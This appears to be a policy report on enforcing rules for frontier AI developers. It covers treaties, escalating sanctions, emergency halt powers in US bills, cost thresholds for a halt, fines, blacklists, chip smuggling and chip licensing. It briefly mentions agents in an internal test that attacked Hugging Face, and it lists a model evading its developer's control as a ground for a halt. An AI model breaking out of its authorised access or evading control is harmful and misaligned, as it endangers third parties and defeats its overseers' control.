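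A temporary treaty could also be useful. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent. That treaty ran for 15 years and could be extended for five more, and either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Soviet Union collapsed soon after signing it, but Russia and the United States made further agreements, and Russia did not suspend its participation in the last of them until 2023.

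Missiles and warheads changed slowly enough for negotiators to write new limits every decade or so, but an AI agreement might need new ones every year. The draft therefore lets the head of the technical body change a training limit immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so the United States or China could still insist on keeping a limit that had become too high.

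## When is enforcement warranted, and how severe should it be?

A government may have reason to act against a developer because the developer broke a rule or because what the developer is doing is dangerous. Often both are true. But a company that files a risk summary three weeks late for a harmless translation model has broken a rule without endangering anyone, while a company that trains a model able to design new viruses may not be breaking any rule.

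### Breaking a rule and creating a danger

Under the current rules, a developer can be dangerous without breaking the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, in the laws of California, New York and Illinois and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Each company must then follow its own framework, so a reckless company may never break the law if its promises are vague, even though a small lapse can put a careful company with strict promises in violation.

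Legislators can close this gap by making the dangerous activity itself a violation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so an inspector would have to prove only the size of the run. But the ban would also cover models that may be harmless. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, took an estimated four and five times the limit to train.

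The two grounds for enforcement, a past breach and a future danger, call for different responses. After a breach, a court can take its time to establish what the company knew and set a penalty to match. The natural response to a danger is a restriction that lasts as long as the danger does and implies no blame. Washington's June directive against Anthropic's models was a restriction of this kind, since it did not accuse the company of any violation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the result a de facto licensing regime and argued that it made a proper federal statute urgent.

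The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, treats rule-breaking and danger as separate grounds for enforcement. A developer that breaks the rules on reports and audits can owe up to $1 million a day. Another section lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", whether or not its developer has broken any rule. Disobeying a suspension order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

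The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June lists four "violations" that could lead an agency to seek to block a model. Three are procedural: missing documents, an unsuitable evaluator, and an evaluator who had too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, by the developer or its evaluator, that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The framework also gives lawmakers the option of forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. If lawmakers chose that option, a developer with a lenient evaluator could avoid the fourth ground, and the agency would have to challenge the evaluator's qualifications instead.

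### Persuasion first

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory of how severe a regulator should be. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up only if the company doesn't respond. The next steps, in order, are a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and loss of the licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

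Persuasion comes first because it takes few resources and many companies will fix a problem once someone points it out. If the regulator opens with a fine, even a willing company learns to prepare a legal defence before fixing the problem. But a less willing company will stall unless it has something to fear, so the regulator's most severe sanction must be one that no company wants to face. The regulator also needs intermediate sanctions, because companies will know that a regulator that can only close them down will hesitate to do so over a moderate offence.

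The European Union has most levels of the enforcement pyramid, from informal talks to information requests, fines and withdrawal from the market. SB 53 has no sanction stronger than a $1 million penalty. In June, the federal government had voluntary promises at the bottom of the pyramid and export controls at the top, with little in between.

### When there is no time to escalate

Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of escalating penalties works best when the regulator and the company will meet again and the harm in the meantime is tolerable. Neither is certain with AI. Strangers can copy published model weights within hours, while the European Commission took almost two years to fine X. A developer may also expect its next model to make it too important for any government to punish, which would give it little reason to care about the threat of a harsher penalty.

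The regulator could start higher up the enforcement pyramid. Braithwaite has since described starting at the bottom as a presumption that strong reasons can override. A plan to publish dangerous model weights the next day would be such a reason, but the regulator would have to learn of it in time.

The regulator could also stop the activity first and try persuasion while it is suspended. An American mine inspector who finds an imminent danger orders the miners out immediately, even if the operator has broken no rule, and any fine comes later. Because the order doesn't punish the operator, the regulator can still start with persuasion, at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, when it turns to blame.

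A third possibility is to address the risks before training or use begins. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined five rules for federal legislation, including risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it in-house. Under the fifth rule, the government could block training or use if a model's capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards hadn't kept up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Developers would know in advance what would lead the government to stop them. But officials would be judging a model before it existed, and even developers are often surprised by what a new model can do.

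Some politicians think the dangers are too great for graduated responses. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, six weeks before Amodei's outline, Politico reported that his company, Anthropic, had been showing members of Congress a more cautious proposal in the form of a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have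 to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

To halt a model, the government would have to go through several steps:

1. An outside evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, examines the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of the listed kinds, it tells the department within 72 hours.
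3. The department makes its own determination and applies to the federal district court in Washington, D.C.
4. A judge decides whether to suspend the model. No other federal department, agency or officer may do so.

In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz collected readers' reactions to the text. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected most to the third and fourth steps. On his reading, the department must show in detail that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge need not defer to the department's view. The draft also instructs the judge to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer and others, but includes no such instruction about the harm of leaving the model running.

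Calvin also thinks the draft bill would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If Calvin is right, the bill could make such an order unenforceable. He concluded that the bill would leave the country less protected against catastrophe than it would be otherwise.

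Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had proposed. He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to those in the FRONTIER Act, but criticised the lack of government licences for evaluators, because unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, thought the bill fell short of Anthropic's own June framework, in which Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

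Bullock also offered the best argument for the high bar: a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse an emergency shutdown power. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, as CNA noted, before issuing the June directive. But a judge can also restrain an abusive official shortly after a halt, and halting first keeps the public safer while the judge deliberates.

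Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers. He agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He added that the draft lets a court stop a developer's internal use of a model, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. By 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

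Cimino's comparison with workplaces is fair when it comes to speed. The federal workplace safety law lets the Labor Secretary ask a judge to restrain an imminent danger, and the judge can issue a first order lasting up to five days without hearing the employer. Mowshowitz replied on thezvi that factories pose ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards.

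The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the leading laboratories have disclosed no incident that came near $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This record wouldn't settle a case, because the test concerns future harm. After the Hugging Face attack, the Commerce Department could have argued that agents able to break into one company could break into a hospital network next. OpenAI would have answered that it had already contained the agents and that no harm was imminent, and it would probably have won under the draft as Calvin describes it.

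### What would let a government halt a model?

The FRONTIER Act also uses the $1 billion and 50-person figures, but it differs more in who decides and when. The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning the developer if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, where the Secretary must justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. Courts can review final orders, but they can review provisional ones only if the developer raises a constitutional claim, so a mistaken order could remain in force for six weeks.

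The bill also allows milder orders. The Secretary could restrict one use of a model, one group of users or one means of access, and would have to state what would end the restriction. The order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not evade it by renaming the model.

Like Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act would bar federal officials, including the president, from using other powers to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could perhaps get around this ban by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

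Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a broader power. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would also require developers to build in the means to slow or shut down their models.

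| Law or proposal | Trigger | Breach needed? | Who can order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents, departure from the framework | Yes | Nobody under this law |
| China's 2023 measures | Refusal to correct a violation, or a serious case | Yes | Regulators |
| EU AI Act, order to reduce a risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | No | European Commission |
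| US mine safety law | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | No | Inspector |
| US workplace safety law | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | No | Federal judge |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Present or impending risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 casualties | No | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk on the same scale, from three listed causes | No | Federal judge |
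| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | System that could cause catastrophic harm | No | Homeland Security |

The next Congress may set a lower bar for halting models. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so such a law would still need some Republican support.

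### What a mistake costs

None of the three federal proposals says how probable a catastrophe must be. A simple calculation gives some idea of what would be sensible.

Suppose officials suspect that a model in training is dangerous and need 45 days to find out. Stopping the work for that time costs $10 million a day, about what it costs to rent 200,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $450 million in total. If the model is dangerous and the work continues, there is a 10% chance that it does $100 billion of damage before the officials finish. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Waiting then costs *p* × 10% × $100 billion on average, and a halt costs less than waiting if

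*p* > $450 million ÷ (0.10 × $100 billion) = 4.5%

The answer depends heavily on the size of the harm:

| Possible damage | Halt if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | Never: the halt costs more even if danger is certain |
| $10 billion | 45% |
| $100 billion | 4.5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.45% |

The first row supports Anthropic's caution, since a full halt is poor value for the smallest harm that its bill covers. The last row supports its critics, because a halt is already worth its cost at a probability of 0.45%, when the chance of disaster within the 45 days is only about 1 in 2,200. No judge would call that imminent. A statute that requires the same imminence for every harm above $1 billion will therefore be too strict for the largest ones. It would work better if it required less certainty as the possible damage grew.

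The same calculation helps determine how severe enforcement should be. If cutting the model's internet access removed the same danger for $1 million a day, it would be worth doing even if the danger were a tenth as likely. Shutting down a popular product might cost $100 million a day, so the danger would have to be ten times as likely to justify it. Officials should therefore look for the cheapest measure that removes most of the danger, and the FRONTIER Act's partial orders would let them impose it. If a competitor is about to finish a similar model, stopping one developer might prevent only half the expected damage, which would double the threshold to 9%.

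### Weak evidence and interested accusers

Officials also need to estimate *p*, and general forecasts about AI are little help. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Those answers concern the whole technology over an unknown number of years, and an official who applied them to a single model would end up halting every model.

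Suppose instead that 1 in 100 models of this size is dangerous. New evidence raises that figure according to how much more often it appears with dangerous models than with safe ones. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Seen if dangerous | Seen if safe | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed a reliable test | 80% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Failed an unreliable test | 80% | 40% | 2.0% |
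| A rival complained | 80% | 60% | 1.3% |
| Refused a trusted inspector | 50% | 5% | 9.2% |

With $100 billion at stake and a threshold of 4.5%, of the two tests, only the reliable one justifies a halt. The rival's complaint hardly changes anything, because a rival has reasons to complain about safe models too, but it may still justify an inspection. At 1.3%, the expected loss from waiting is about $130 million, so a $5 million inspection is worthwhile if it reduces that loss by even a twentieth.

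Even with the reliable test, about 12 of every 13 halted models would be safe. The policy would still save money on average, but officials would look foolish most of the time, and developers could truthfully report many needless delays. Compensating developers who cooperated and were wrongly halted might make the policy easier to sustain.

An enforcer's own interests also shift the threshold. A rival government loses nothing from the halt and may gain from it, so it will want to act on even a slight suspicion. The developer's home state has the opposite bias. If nine-tenths of the damage would fall abroad and the home state counts only its own share, it will wait until the probability of damage reaches 45%. This is a reason for someone with no stake in the race, such as an international body or an independent evaluator, to estimate the danger before either government acts.

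### Tests for coercion across borders

For the largest harms, this arithmetic gives absurd results. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at more than $13 million. If officials apply that figure to everyone alive, a halt becomes worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds about 1 in 20 million. A government could use such a low threshold to justify almost anything, including an attack on a foreign data centre. Coercion inside another country therefore needs limits that don't depend on one government's estimate.

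In *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty proposed six tests for military intervention. These tests are also a useful check on severe sanctions.

- *Just cause.* There must be large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, either happening or likely. The loss of life can result from a state's neglect as well as its deliberate acts. An unsupervised project likely to cause a pandemic could qualify, but $1 billion in property damage could not.
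- *Right intention.* The main purpose must be to prevent suffering. A government whose own companies would profit from the intervention will have trouble convincing anyone, and it would be more credible if it acted together with countries that have no AI industry.
- *Last resort.* Governments must have explored the peaceful options, but they needn't have tried each one if they have reasonable grounds to think it would fail. This leaves some room for a fast-moving danger.
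- *Proportionate means.* The action should be no larger, longer or more intense than it has to be.
- *Reasonable prospects.* The action must have a fair chance of working and be unlikely to make things worse. The commission accepted that this practically rules out force against the Security Council's permanent members, which include the United States and China.
- *Right authority.* The Security Council should decide. If it fails to act, the commission would turn to the General Assembly or a regional organisation.

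The commission wanted a neutral source to establish the facts but set no precise standard of proof. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its members act on credible evidence of a forbidden project.

UN members endorsed the responsibility to protect in 2005, but they didn't adopt the six tests, and they limited it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, which doesn't cover an AI accident. The Libyan war of 2011 also showed how hard it is to enforce right intention. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO's campaign continued until rebels had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China, which had let the resolution pass, accused NATO of exceeding it. They would be at least as suspicious of an American-led operation against a Chinese laboratory.

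### From late paperwork to a forbidden release

Late paperwork belongs at the bottom of the pyramid. A letter with a deadline will usually be enough, and a daily fine can follow if it isn't. But if the missing document is the risk assessment for a powerful new model, as the Midas Project alleged of OpenAI's Astra, nobody outside the company can estimate the danger. A regulator with the power to delay the release should do so until the document arrives. Deliberately false paperwork deserves a penalty the first time, because every other check relies on accurate paperwork. No filing offence comes close to justifying coercion across a border.

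A refusal to admit inspectors can justify a temporary halt by itself. In the example above, the refusal raised the probability of danger from 1% to 9.2%, more than the failed test did. The halt is also less harsh because the developer can shorten it by admitting the inspectors. But a refusal justifies a halt only if an honest developer would have admitted the inspector. If the inspector worked for a competitor or a hostile government, most safe developers would refuse too, so the refusal would be very weak evidence of danger. In that case, the regulator should offer a neutral inspector before ordering a halt.

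When a developer conceals an incident, officials should deal with any danger before assigning blame. If the fault that caused the incident remains, they can restrict the model until the developer fixes it. The penalty should be much higher for hiding an incident than for having one, or developers will keep quiet. It must also account for the chance that the developer is never caught. A developer that expects to save $50 million by hiding an incident, with a one in five chance of discovery, will be deterred only by a penalty above $250 million, which is 250 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. If the concealed incident killed many people abroad and the home state protected the developer, the affected countries might have just cause for severe sanctions. Force would still be hard to justify if the danger had passed.

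When a developer starts a prohibited training run, officials are justified in skipping most milder measures and ordering it to stop. If it ignores the order, they can cut off its electricity or take away its chips. The developer knew the limit, and a pause does relatively little harm because training can resume from a checkpoint. If the developer went slightly over the limit because of a counting error, officials should still stop the run but can be lenient about the penalty.

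Once a developer has released model weights in violation of the rules, harsher enforcement can't undo the release. Shutting the developer down won't retrieve the copies, and bombing its data centre would fail the test of reasonable prospects for the same reason. A heavy penalty may discourage the next developer, but officials who want to prevent the harm have to act before publication, when the evidence is less certain.

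## How well do non-military tools work?

Governments can restrain a developer without force or sabotage by making violations unprofitable or by taking away the means to commit them. A developer that pays a fine keeps its chips, staff and models, and can decide that breaking the rule is worth the fine.

### How large does a fine have to be?

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. If *p* is the chance that the company has to pay, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from the violation, the fine deters when

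*p* × *F* > *G*, which means *F* > *G* ÷ *p*

Suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion a year, and a rule requires two months of safety tests before it releases a new model. Skipping the tests would let it sell the model two months sooner and raise its revenue in those months by 10%. Two months' revenue is about $6.7 billion, so it would gain about $670 million. If the developer expects a 50% chance of being fined, the fine has to exceed about $1.3 billion to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average.

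The maximum fines in some current and proposed laws fall well short of that:

| Law or bill | Calculation | Maximum fine | Share of the $1.3 billion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of $20 billion | $600 million | 45% |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (bill), repeat violation | 60 days at $3 million | $180 million | 14% |
| Schatz–Warner (bill) | 60 days at $250,000 | $15 million | 1% |

All three amounts are below the developer's $670 million gain, so none would deter it even if it were certain to pay. The EU maximum is based on turnover in the previous financial year, which was $20 billion for this fast-growing company, half its current level. If the Commission decided the case a year later, the maximum would be 3% of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion. The gain in this example is a sixtieth of a year's revenue, so the maximum EU fine would deter a company of steady size if the chance of paying it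 were above 56%, though regulators rarely impose the maximum.

The model leaves out several things that would make a fine more effective. Customers may leave after a scandal, victims may sue, and a court may also take away the profit, as California has asked in its suit against OpenAI. Executives may fear punishment that the company can't take for them, such as the prison sentences the FRONTIER Act would allow for wilfully disobeying a suspension order.

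Other omissions make the fine look more effective than it is. If the company pays two years late and could earn 15% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine has to be nearly $1.8 billion to deter it. A start-up close to bankruptcy can't pay more than it owns, so raising the fine beyond that adds no deterrence. And a developer that expects its next model to dominate the market may value those two months at far more than $670 million.

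The condition also does not account for how much harm the violation could do. A $1.4 billion fine would deter this developer whether the tests guarded against a nuisance or a pandemic, but if officials misjudged *p* or *G*, the mistake would matter far more if the tests guarded against a pandemic.

In July 2019, Facebook's shares rose after reports that the FTC would fine it $5 billion over privacy. The fine was one of the largest on a technology company and equaled about 9% of Facebook's revenue in the previous year. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the settlement to change the business much. It doesn't prove that the fine did no harm, because Facebook had already warned investors to expect one of up to $5 billion.

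### Court orders, market bans and blacklists

Incapacitation doesn't depend on what the developer expects to gain. It depends on whether somebody controls a thing the developer can't do without.

| Tool | Who controls it | How fast it acts | How developers evade it | In use today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | Judges with authority over the company | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Appeals, or work outside the court's reach | Yes, but no court is known to have halted a frontier training run |
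| Market ban | Market states and the EU | Days to years | Disguised locations, resellers, downloaded weights | Yes |
| Blacklist | Mainly the US Commerce and Treasury departments | At once, but the investigation may take years | Subsidiaries and front companies | Yes |
| Chip export controls | The US and other countries in the chip supply chain | Months or years, because delivered chips keep working | Smuggling, rented chips, domestic chips | Yes |
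| Cloud cut-off by state order | States with authority over the cloud company or its chips | Minutes once the provider acts | Front companies, many small rentals | Partly, since November 2026 |
| Renewable chip licence | Whoever can issue licences | When the current licence runs out | Tampering, older chips | No |

A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes before hearing from the other side, but the judge has to know what to prohibit. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, and a company that ignores it risks daily fines for contempt.

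Italy's ban on ChatGPT soon changed OpenAI's behaviour, but many people who wanted the product probably went on using it. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked users in the country, then restored the service four weeks later after changing its privacy notices and controls. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using software to get round internet blocks. A ban would be even less effective against a developer that had published its model's weights.

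A blacklist cuts a company off from suppliers. American firms need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and Treasury sanctions can freeze a company's assets and bar Americans from dealing with it. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering both measures against Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. According to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, American officials alleged that Moonshot had used distillation, training its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and had acquired banned chips. The Chinese embassy called the claims unfounded.

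A blacklisted company can trade through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. In 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to extend its blacklist automatically to certain affiliates, but that November it suspended the rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Investigations also take time. American authorities examined Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, for more than two years before blacklisting it in November 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia, Megaspeed's main supplier, had stopped selling to it 17 months earlier, in June 2025.

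### How many chips get through?

US controls on chip exports to China, introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later, are the largest attempt so far to keep AI developers from getting computing power. They show how well a government can keep chips from a developer, although they aren't a safety measure.

Smugglers usually buy servers containing the chips through a company in a country where the sale is legal, then send them on to China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes an American case in which defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Nvidia requires inspections of its high-end servers, but Nvidia and the server makers often leave the inspections to local sales staff, who have an interest in selling more. Trading the chips is legal inside China. The US Justice Department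 has brought roughly six smuggling cases.

The most detailed public estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch reached it in two ways:

- *Chips leaving legal channels.* Epoch added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total for allegations that might be false or overstated and raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected, assuming that investigators find about a quarter. This gave a median of 530,000.
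- *Chips on sale in China.* Epoch multiplied the likely number of black-market vendors by the likely sales of each, then added chips that buyers had imported without a vendor. This gave 700,000.

Epoch got the combined figure by averaging random draws from the two models. Much of the uncertainty comes from the assumed detection rate, which Epoch lets range from about 10% to 80%. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000, but the two estimates aren't independent because both started from work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024.

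Customs records are a useful separate check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, although countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate and thinks that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, but SemiAnalysis gave no chip count and didn't explain how it calculated the gigawatt figure. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reported that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, who had long said there was no evidence of smuggling to China,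 told a Senate committee on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips.

Epoch's median estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so the controls may have limited China's supply considerably. But a single developer needs far less computing power than a country. About 7,800 H100s running at half their maximum speed could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in 30 days. That is just over 1% of the 660,000. Stopping 90% of the smuggling would still leave enough chips for several such runs at once.

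The US government has also chosen to let many chips through. In January 2026 it began reviewing some exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. Reuters reported that the administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026. Not every approved sale goes ahead, and many of these chips are less advanced than the ones smugglers prefer, but approvals on this scale show how much the strength of a control depends on the government that runs it.

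### Renting chips in another country

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't import the newest chips could rent them abroad. Export controls covered where a chip went but not who used it, so engineers in Shenzhen could train a model on a server located legally in Malaysia. American officials say Moonshot used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand this way. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, mostly from domestic companies and foreign clouds.

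The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at half their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

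The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new rule can cover chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. This may be the most useful part of the rule for a safety regulator, because an ordinary export control loses its force once the chips arrive. Chip exporters must also obtain records of a data centre's checks on its customers and treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign.

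Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence before the cut-off applies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027 and is long enough to finish many training runs. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reported that Chinese companies had also tried to secure capacity abroad before the rule appeared.

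The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a developer might rent the equivalent of just under 750 chips from each of ten unconnected providers. That would be awkward for one large training run but adequate for experiments. The recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use are exempt, so a customer could also try to pass off other work as one of these.

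Sanctions can lead a provider to cut off cloud services even when no government has ordered it to. In July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. A supplier that fears penalties may therefore act much faster than a regulator, but it may also go further than the law requires and then back down.

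SemiAnalysis argues against a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese developers. According to Tom's Hardware, its reasoning is that American authorities can monitor rented chips outside China and cut off a customer's access, but can't do either with smuggled or Chinese-made chips, which a total ban would encourage developers to use. The argument is also strong for safety enforcement, which needs leverage over developers that break the rules. But rentals provide that leverage only if somebody monitors them and is prepared to end them, which was rare for years.

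### Have the controls held Chinese models back?

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average, on Epoch AI's index of test results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July, Kimi K3 also performed well below the newest frontier models on tests of hacking skill (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

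CAISI also thinks the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disagrees, citing an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. It adds that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has political interests.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish than its size. Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese laboratories lack chips more than anything else, and that they might have caught up with equal hardware. But American companies also have more money to spend, and there is no China without controls to compare against. Some Chinese developers had also bought chips early. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, was one of only five Chinese companies with a comparably large stock, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

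Distillation further complicates the comparison. Anthropic says three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If distillation helped them keep up, the chip shortage may have hurt them more than the seven-month gap suggests. But Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that some experts doubt Fable was the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together.

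Even if the controls caused the whole gap, they delayed Chinese developers by only months. That delay could still be valuable if regulators used it to prepare, but the controls didn't stop those developers from building an advanced model. The November rule may have a larger effect. AFP reports in The Straits Times that the new restrictions have largely cut Chinese laboratories off from newer chips, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model on Huawei chips. Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work, but power is cheap in China and the state subsidises the chips.

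### Chips that need permission to run

Export controls can't affect a chip after a smuggler has delivered it. Several researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop working without a current licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), includes such "offline licensing" in its plan for a worldwide pause button. It would work roughly like this:

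1. A licensing body issues a digital licence for a particular chip, valid for a set time or number of operations, and signs it with a secret key.
2. A security processor beside the AI chip checks the signature and lets the chip run. The chip needn't be online, because its owner can load the licence by hand.
3. The processor counts down the remaining allowance.
4. If the body refuses a new licence, the chip stops when the allowance runs out.

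With 30-day licences, a refusal to renew a licence would take effect after 15 days on average. Daily licences would stop a dangerous run sooner, but a fault at the licensing body could then shut down thousands of harmless data centres by the next day.

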